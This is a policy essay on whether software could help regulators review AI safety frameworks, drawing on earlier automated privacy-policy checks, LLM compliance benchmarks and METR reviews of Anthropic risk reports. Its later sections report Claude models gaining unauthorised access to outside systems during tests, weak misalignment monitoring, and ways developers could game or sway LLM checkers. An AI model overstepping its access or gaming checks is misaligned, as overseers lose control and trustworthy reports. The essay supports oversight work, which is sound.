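A 2023 amendment to South Korea's privacy law gave the Personal Information Protection Commission the power to evaluate privacy policies. Each year the commission chooses a set of organisations and assesses whether their policies are adequate, readable and easy to find. Experts and a panel of users take part in the scoring, so this systematic review of policy text still relies on people.

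The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, released a free website auditing tool in January 2024. The tool opens a site in a browser and records the site's cookies and connections, so an auditor can collect evidence without specialist software. It does not check the privacy policy against Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR.

The EDPB's coordinated action for 2026 covers those articles and Article 12, and 25 authorities are taking part. This is the closest that European regulators have come to a joint completeness check. Each authority chooses organisations in its own country and either opens formal investigations or gathers facts, usually with a shared questionnaire. The authorities then compare their findings, and the EDPB publishes a joint report. Its reports on earlier actions came out early in the following year, so this one should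 appear in early 2027.

An authority can use a questionnaire to ask how a company decides on its retention periods, which reading the company's policy would not reveal. But questionnaires take staff time for every organisation, and the authority has to trust or verify the answers. Language models could do the first reading of the policies with little staff time, and the authority could then use the questionnaire for questions the policies leave open.

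### Why the pilots didn't lead to regular use

Neither California nor the FTC appears to have explained why its pilot went no further. The researchers documented several obstacles, but how each one affected the two offices can only be inferred.

Norman Sadeh, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, said that people would have to validate the system's findings before any enforcement. *Mobile App Behavior Often Appears at Odds With Privacy Policies* (Spice, 2016) adds that systematically reviewing the flagged apps would take a lot of manpower. One lawyer spending half an hour on each of the 16,536 potential inconsistencies from the 2017 study would need about five years to finish, so the software would have flagged them far faster than lawyers could review them.

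To address this, Sadeh suggested scoring the apps and sending letters to the developers of the worst ones, asking for clarification. The ICO and the SDTB later did something similar with cookies, and it worked. California could have tried it too, so a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain why the pilot stopped. Hogan Lovells attributes the Netherlands' previously weak cookie enforcement partly to limited resources and partly to an unclear division of work between two regulators. Extra money for the data protection authority strengthened enforcement.

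The standard of proof was a documented obstacle for the FTC because MAPS could show only that an app accessed data. That explains why the FTC couldn't put the tool's flags straight into a complaint. It is a less convincing reason for abandoning the tool, since a federal agency could have run nine apps and recorded their traffic with modest effort.

Legal interpretation was also uncertain. Both systems flag practices that a policy doesn't mention, but Zimmeck and colleagues note that American statutes have no clear default rule for interpreting silence. The FTC's case against Path, a social network, gives their approach some support. Path's policy said its app collected "certain information" and gave examples such as IP address and browser type. The FTC decided that this did not cover the contact data the app was also collecting. But Path's policy implied that its examples were representative,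 so a company whose policy never raised the subject could argue that its case was different. There is much less room for dispute when a site stores a cookie after a visitor clicks "reject."

False alarms probably mattered less than one might expect. About a quarter of the flags in California and a sixth of those the researchers could resolve in the FTC trial were wrong, but the California lawyers still considered the tool useful. How much a false alarm matters depends on how long it takes to identify. A website operator who receives a mistaken letter about cookies can check by opening the site, while a lawyer checking an app has to interpret a policy and then have someone examine the code.

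The difficulty of maintaining the tool after the research ended is a plausible explanation, but nobody involved seems to have given it publicly. MAPS downloaded apps through unofficial software that Google could have blocked at any time, and it relied on a list of Android functions that somebody would have had to update as Android changed. The National Science Foundation and the American defence research agency DARPA had paid for much of the work, and research grants seldom cover years of technical support for a regulator. Harris, who had announced the California collaboration, left for the Senate in January 2017, which may have left the tool without its main supporter in the office.

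The ICO avoided this difficulty by buying a service from Boltive. For as long as the ICO pays, Boltive has to keep its scanner working as websites change. The initial contract ran until 6 November 2026, with an option to extend it to May 2027.

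## What the record implies for reviewing AI safety frameworks

A state office that wanted to check AI safety frameworks by machine could probably collect all of them in an afternoon. MAPS, by contrast, found nothing it could analyse behind 31% of the policy links it followed. Most of the steps after collection would be harder than for privacy policies, because the wording is less standard, the law is newer and the statements concern risks, which are harder to observe than data.

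### Five points of comparison

Software was useful for reviewing privacy policies largely because there were so many of them. A researcher estimating how common a problem is among 200,000 policies can tolerate a tool that gets one in twenty wrong. An attorney general reviewing about a dozen AI safety frameworks wants findings about each individual developer, and each developer has lawyers who will dispute a mistake. With so few frameworks, a person can read everything the tool has read, which makes machine review easier to supervise but also less necessary.

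Differences in wording should make AI safety frameworks harder to review than privacy policies, although better tools have already removed much of this difficulty. Privacy policies borrow from templates and from one another, so a thousand retention clauses will include most of the ways to write one. AI developers don't share terms even for their main concepts. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and the more severe "Critical". Google DeepMind's framework from the same year used "Critical Capability Level" for any point at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A word-counting classifier such as MAPS would treat the two uses of "critical" as the same. A language model would probably distinguish them, because each developer defines its terms.

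The developers' conclusions are harder to pin down than their terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page companion to the company's framework, rates claims by likelihood. It rates unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" (roughly, unnoticed harmful aims that a model has across most situations) as "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A program can confirm that the conclusion and its supporting claims are present, which may be all that a completeness check needs. But four moderately strong arguments add up to a very strong one only if they don't share the same weakness, and judging that takes someone who understands the tests behind them. A program could still use the ratings to compare successive reports and flag any claim that had changed from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

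Untested legal terms also make review harder. The GDPR's vaguest phrases at least come with official guidelines, but the AI laws are new or not yet in force. No public ruling seems to explain how much a developer must write about its "approach" to a topic, or when a model counts as "substantially modified", so whoever wrote the checklist would have to guess. Software would fairly apply the same guess to every developer, but a court could later reject it, which would invalidate every result that depended on it.

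AI safety frameworks probably differ most from privacy policies in their conditional commitments. Under privacy law, the condition is usually a simple fact about the company, such as whether it sends data abroad, which a reviewer can establish with a questionnaire. In an AI framework, the condition may be the capability of a future model or the conduct of a rival. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

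Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a developer has met such a condition. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's threshold for early warning of risks from automated research, with access to a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A program with only the published text could not have settled the matter.

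The table shows how far a machine could get with one passage from each of the three developers.

| Passage | What the text can establish | What the reviewer would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | The company gives a conclusion and four supporting claims | Test results, and a judgement on whether the four claims are independent |
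| OpenAI, 2025: requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The commitment has an exception | Whether a rival has done this, and whether OpenAI has used the exception |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: a "Critical Capability Level" marks heightened risk | The company defines thresholds | Whether any model has reached one |

The AI laws do make completeness easier to check in one respect, because every large developer must cover all ten topics and reviewers don't have to work out which ones apply. If a developer never mentions the security of its model weights, it has left a gap, unless it covers the topic in another document.

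Finally, labelled examples are much scarcer for AI safety frameworks than for privacy policies. Privacy researchers have OPP-115, APP-350 and several newer corpora. A dozen frameworks would be too few to train a classifier. Language models don't need that training, but a regulator would still need labelled documents to measure how often a model was wrong.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a checklist for part of this work. It is a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests in model documentation, with a minimum and a full level of compliance. If people graded a model's answers, the minimum level requires the developer to report their qualifications and institutional affiliation, and the full level adds the number of graders and how they were recruited. If software did the grading, the developer must state whether anyone validated it against human graders or another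 program. Human and automated reviewers would probably agree on whether a document meets most of these requirements. However, the requirements only cover whether the information is reported, so a developer that says it did no validation still complies.

### Trials of machine reading on AI documents

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models judge AI documentation the way people with legal training do. The standard was the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Companies publish little or none of the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. For each excerpt, the model first planned how the system would meet or breach one article of the Act, then wrote from the viewpoint of a company trying to show that it complied.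 Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

The annotators' agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. That is just inside the doubtful range and close to the law students' figure for location collection in OPP-115. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one harsh annotator and one lenient one, and removing both raises alpha to 0.786. A regulator might get a similar improvement by having its reviewers discuss some sample documents first, since differences in strictness are easier to correct than differences in understanding.

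The researchers gave ten language models the same task and compared each model's score with the middle one of the three human scores. These are five of the results:

| Model | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 |

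Gemini's scores were within one point of the experts' scores on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Developers have since released much stronger models, which would probably agree with the experts more closely.

Gemini's 0.863 does not show that it was more reliable than the experts, at 0.651. The middle of three scores is easier to match than any one person's score because it cancels out some individual harshness and leniency. The weighted kappa also gives little weight to near misses. It counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of one point counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four. But the difference between 2 and 3 would matter a lot to a regulator that opened a file on every document scoring 2 or less.

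Some models were also too lenient. The weakest, o3 mini, gave higher scores than the experts did on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower scores on 1.7%. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, which reduced its leniency but made it worse on every other measure. A regulator who looks only at an average score could overlook this problem, because a lenient model will miss gaps while seeming to agree with people fairly well.

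The test may also have been easier than real work, because each planned breach was supposed to show in the text. A real company is more likely to leave its failings out. The human scores also don't fully match the plans, since the team steered only a third of the excerpts towards compliance but 43% of the scores were 4 or 5. Some of the planned breaches may never have reached the text, or the experts may have overlooked them or thought them minor. If the experts overlooked a breach, a model that also overlooked it would have received credit for agreeing. Someone could check this against the plans, which still exist.

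*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 commercial and public tools. Most are questionnaires, and only three accept documentation, so the typical checker's results reflect what the user believes about the system.

Ten of the 12 tools cover the Act's rules on prohibited practices and on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five cover each of the detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Six cover the duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which are the nearest European equivalent of the American framework laws. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tools' coverage ends where compliance starts to require evidence. Privacy researchers similarly left legitimate interests and retention out of their tests because those requirements were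 hard to score.

None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The study also shows a checker abandoning a wrong answer after the user correctly objected, but a tool that gives way so easily may also accept a mistaken objection from a company.

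Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports from eight of the questionnaires, using six invented scenarios. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate when the tool lacks a fact, but the reports often did not specify which fact was missing. The researchers did not write a legal answer key, so their study has no error rate to compare with those of the privacy tools.

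Neither study used a real AI safety framework. Anthropic's August report does include a machine review of a real safety disclosure, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, Claude, so the review was far from independent. A single review also provides no measure of agreement.

### An illustration with 240 decisions

This example is invented, apart from the tool's error rates. Suppose 12 developers each have to meet 20 requirements, which makes 240 decisions, the same number as in the 2017 test by Zimmeck and colleagues. Suppose also that the frameworks contain 12 real gaps. A tool with the 2017 system's recall (86%) and false-alarm rate (5%) would produce roughly these results:

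| | Real gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 217 | 219 |
| Total | 12 | 228 | 240 |

Slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong, compared with about a quarter in the 2017 test, even though the tool is no worse. Real problems made up 15% of the decisions in 2017 but only 5% here, which leaves fewer real gaps to find and more chances for a false alarm. Companies with large legal departments and only 20 requirements to meet may well leave few gaps, so a regulator should expect a result like this. The tool would be right on 227 of the 240 decisions, one fewer than a program that never flagged anything.

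If each decision takes a lawyer 15 minutes, checking all 240 takes 60 hours. Checking only the 21 flags takes a little over five hours but misses two of the 12 gaps. Saving 55 hours a year is a weak reason to build, test and maintain a tool. Testing also cancels the saving, because the office can't measure the tool's recall until a lawyer has made all 240 decisions. Even then, finding 10 of 12 gaps would be consistent with a true recall between about 52% and 98%.

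A language model would read the text better than the 2017 system did. With 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, it would produce about 11 correct flags and five false ones. That would make it a good second check that could catch what a lawyer had missed, but it still wouldn't save much labour.

The case is stronger for model documentation. If each of the 12 developers released eight new or substantially modified models a year, the office would receive 96 reports. Checking each report against 20 requirements would take 1,920 decisions, or 480 hours. At the 2017 error rates and the same proportion of gaps, the tool would produce about 173 flags, which a lawyer could check in 43 hours. It would miss about 13 gaps, so the office would also want to read a random sample of the reports without flags.

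Software is even better suited to reviewing revisions. A simple program can show every sentence that differs between two versions without making any legal judgement. In the August report, Anthropic lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A lawyer could decide whether the new thresholds are easier or harder to cross. A language model could help identify less obvious changes, such as a "will" that became a "may" in a passage about something else.

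Software may be most useful for handling incident reports, though nobody knows yet how many will arrive. An official could use a model to sort them by urgency, find earlier reports of similar failures and flag cases where two developers describe the same weakness. Recall would matter much more than precision, because missing one serious report could be much worse than reading ten minor ones. California keeps these reports confidential, so the state would also need a model it could run without sending them to an AI company.

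### What could stand in for app analysis

Zimmeck's tools could examine an app because its code was on the user's phone. An AI developer's risk assessments, security systems and internal use of its models are inside the company. Several kinds of outside evidence could cover parts of this, but none covers as much as an app's code and network traffic did.

Evaluating a released model is the closest match to checking a privacy policy by running the app and recording its traffic. An outside tester can check claims about what the model can do or how often it refuses dangerous requests, but learns little about models that the developer uses only internally. Testing also cannot show who has access to a model's weights, or whether the company's managers followed their own procedure before releasing it.

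Audits go further because the auditor can see internal material. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and METR's voluntary assessments give some idea of what they might find. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Four large developers were willing to be assessed by an outsider, at least as an experiment.

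METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how much the public text can leave out. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

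A program that had read only the public version could not have reached that conclusion about monitoring. It could have confirmed that Anthropic described its monitoring in an appendix with a section on limitations, and it might have rated the report highly for candour.

In an earlier review, the missing evidence favored the company. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed, but evidence from elsewhere led it to agree. Including the missing material would have made the company look better in February and worse in August, so a regulator can't correct for what it hasn't seen by making its checker stricter or more lenient.

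An accurate sentence can also leave out most of what a reader wants to know. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public August report as stating that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Almost any checker would pass the published sentence, because it includes a number and matches the central estimate.

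Outside reviewers face restrictions too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR on much of the assessment.

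Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. The unflattering findings that Anthropic let through in October are some evidence that METR is not too friendly. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A state auditor with a legal right to see documents would not have this problem.

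Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence first, so that other scientists can form their own view of the risk and of the investigators. If she is right, better access alone won't let reviewers do what the app checkers did. Zimmeck's system could find a mismatch because "the app shares location" is a definite statement, but a claim like "expected harm is low" can stay arguable even after a reviewer has seen everything.

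Incident records offer more definite evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A regulator could compare a record like this with a framework's promises about isolating models during tests. This would be similar to finding that Snapchat's app sent location data contrary to its privacy policy.

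Anthropic's investigation also shows how a machine search can fail. The company used an AI agent to look for transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, and a scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the gap in August only because they were assembling material that METR had requested. As with the dead links in MAPS, accurate analysis could not help with documents the system never received.

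Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million, or just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a very small test of recall, and all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. The search might still have missed an incident that looked quite different.

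Whistleblowers can supply information that no outside search would find. California bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. An employee could point to a paragraph in a framework that the company doesn't follow, and a language model could help an official compare it with hundreds of pages of internal documents. But whistleblowers come forward unpredictably, as Hickman did with his findings about Snapchat, so a regulator can't plan a yearly review around them.

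### Writing for the checker

Developers will probably learn what a state's software checks for and write their documents accordingly. This already happens by accident in privacy law, where policy generators help sites pass completeness checks whether or not the text describes what the sites actually do. Marino and colleagues warn that AI developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better verdict from a model. Tao and colleagues note that a user can leave out facts, choose ambiguous descriptions or keep arguing with a chatbot until the answer improves.

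Language models can respond to the style of a text as well as its content. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that models judging the safety of AI-written answers agreed with human raters only 62% to 71% of the time. The researchers also had answers reworded to be longer without adding information, and found that such superficial changes could sway the judges. The judges were early models, and their task was different from reading a framework. Still, a regulator has good reason to run a similar test on its own checker, by padding a poor framework with fluent text and seeing whether the score rises.

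*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found a similar weakness in education, where models' marks depended more on surface features of the writing than human marks did. The models also bunched their marks towards the middle and shared one another's errors. This weakens the case for taking a majority vote among models, as Brackin did with privacy policies. If all three models overrate the same polished paragraph, the vote won't correct the error. The study recommends that each institution validate a model on its own assignments and repeat this whenever the model changes. A state office would struggle to do that with a dozen frameworks.

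Using AI models to review AI safety frameworks creates a conflict of interest that privacy regulators didn't have. The strongest models come from companies that must publish frameworks, so a state might use Claude to check Anthropic's framework or GPT to check OpenAI's. A developer could benefit without cheating, because its lawyers would naturally use the company's own model to draft and review the framework, and that model might then rate the result more favorably. A regulator could reduce the problem by never using a developer's model on that developer's documents, and by keeping a downloadable model from another company for comparison.

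Writing for the checker could even be useful if the questions are demanding enough. "Does the framework discuss outside assessors?" can be answered with one bland sentence. Better questions would cover who the assessors were, what they saw, and whether the developer could veto or redact their findings. METR already opens its reviews with this kind of information. Even if a developer answered such questions only to satisfy a machine, an auditor could check the answers and show whether they were false.

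Because a developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise as little as possible. A checker that only counted topics would pass a framework that mentioned every topic but committed to little. Reviewers could counter this by asking for named thresholds, deadlines and decision-makers, although the state might lack the power to insist on all of them under California's sparse wording. New York's requirement to describe the topics "in detail" probably gives its officials a better basis for asking.

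### Acting on a flag

Privacy regulators got their best results by writing to many companies about a fault that was easy to see and fix, as the ICO did with cookies. An attorney general could do something similar for topics missing from safety frameworks. With a dozen developers, the office could write to all of them in a day, and most would probably add the missing paragraph. But while the ICO could revisit a website to check whether it had stopped setting cookies, the attorney general could not tell from the new paragraph whether anything had changed inside the company.

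The maximum penalties are smaller too. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The highest maximum in the AI laws, $3 million per violation, is less than 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer might reasonably worry more about the publicity. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but no court has yet decided how to count them.

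The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would limit what flags about false statements could prove. Suppose a tool finds that a framework promises continuous monitoring and an incident report describes an agent that nobody monitored. This would be an excellent lead, but to win a case, the state would probably have to find out what the company knew when it wrote the framework, by obtaining internal documents and questioning employees. The FTC faced a milder version of the same problem with MAPS, whose flags could not prove a violation by themselves.

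The California lawyers who tried Zimmeck's system faced thousands of apps and had to decide which flags deserved their time. An AI office with 21 flags has an advantage because it can follow up on every one, and in Illinois it could ask the yearly auditor to look into them.

### How far the precedent carries

The main reason for optimism is that automated tools have become much better at reading policies. Early researchers needed policies labelled by law students to train classifiers that often missed things, while later teams got better results by writing prompts. A state that starts checking frameworks in 2027 can begin with models far better than those used in any of these studies. It also has few enough documents for people to verify every result, so false alarms would do little harm and the office could learn from them. Regular checks would also make it easier to compare each framework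 with last year's.

The argument that the privacy precedent is misleading starts with which methods regulators kept using. Neither California nor the FTC is known to have brought a case using the tools that compared policies with apps. Many companies changed their conduct after cookie tests, which don't require reading policies. AI safety has no equivalent test that can be run from outside the company. A regulator that cited the privacy tools' high scores would be relying on the part of the record that led to the least enforcement.

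A passing result could also mislead people. Tao and colleagues warn that compliance checkers can create a false sense of compliance, and a pass from a state office would carry more weight than one from a free website. A company whose framework covered all ten topics could advertise that the state had found no gaps, and few readers would know that the check had tested only whether the framework contained statements on those topics.

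This second case seems stronger on the questions that matter most, such as whether a developer's monitoring works. It is a much weaker argument against using software to compare versions, sort incident reports or find a missing topic, because those jobs need little legal judgement and a person can check the answers quickly. The offices would still have to pay separately for inspections, auditors and technical staff, and a cheap checker could make it politically easier to delay that spending.
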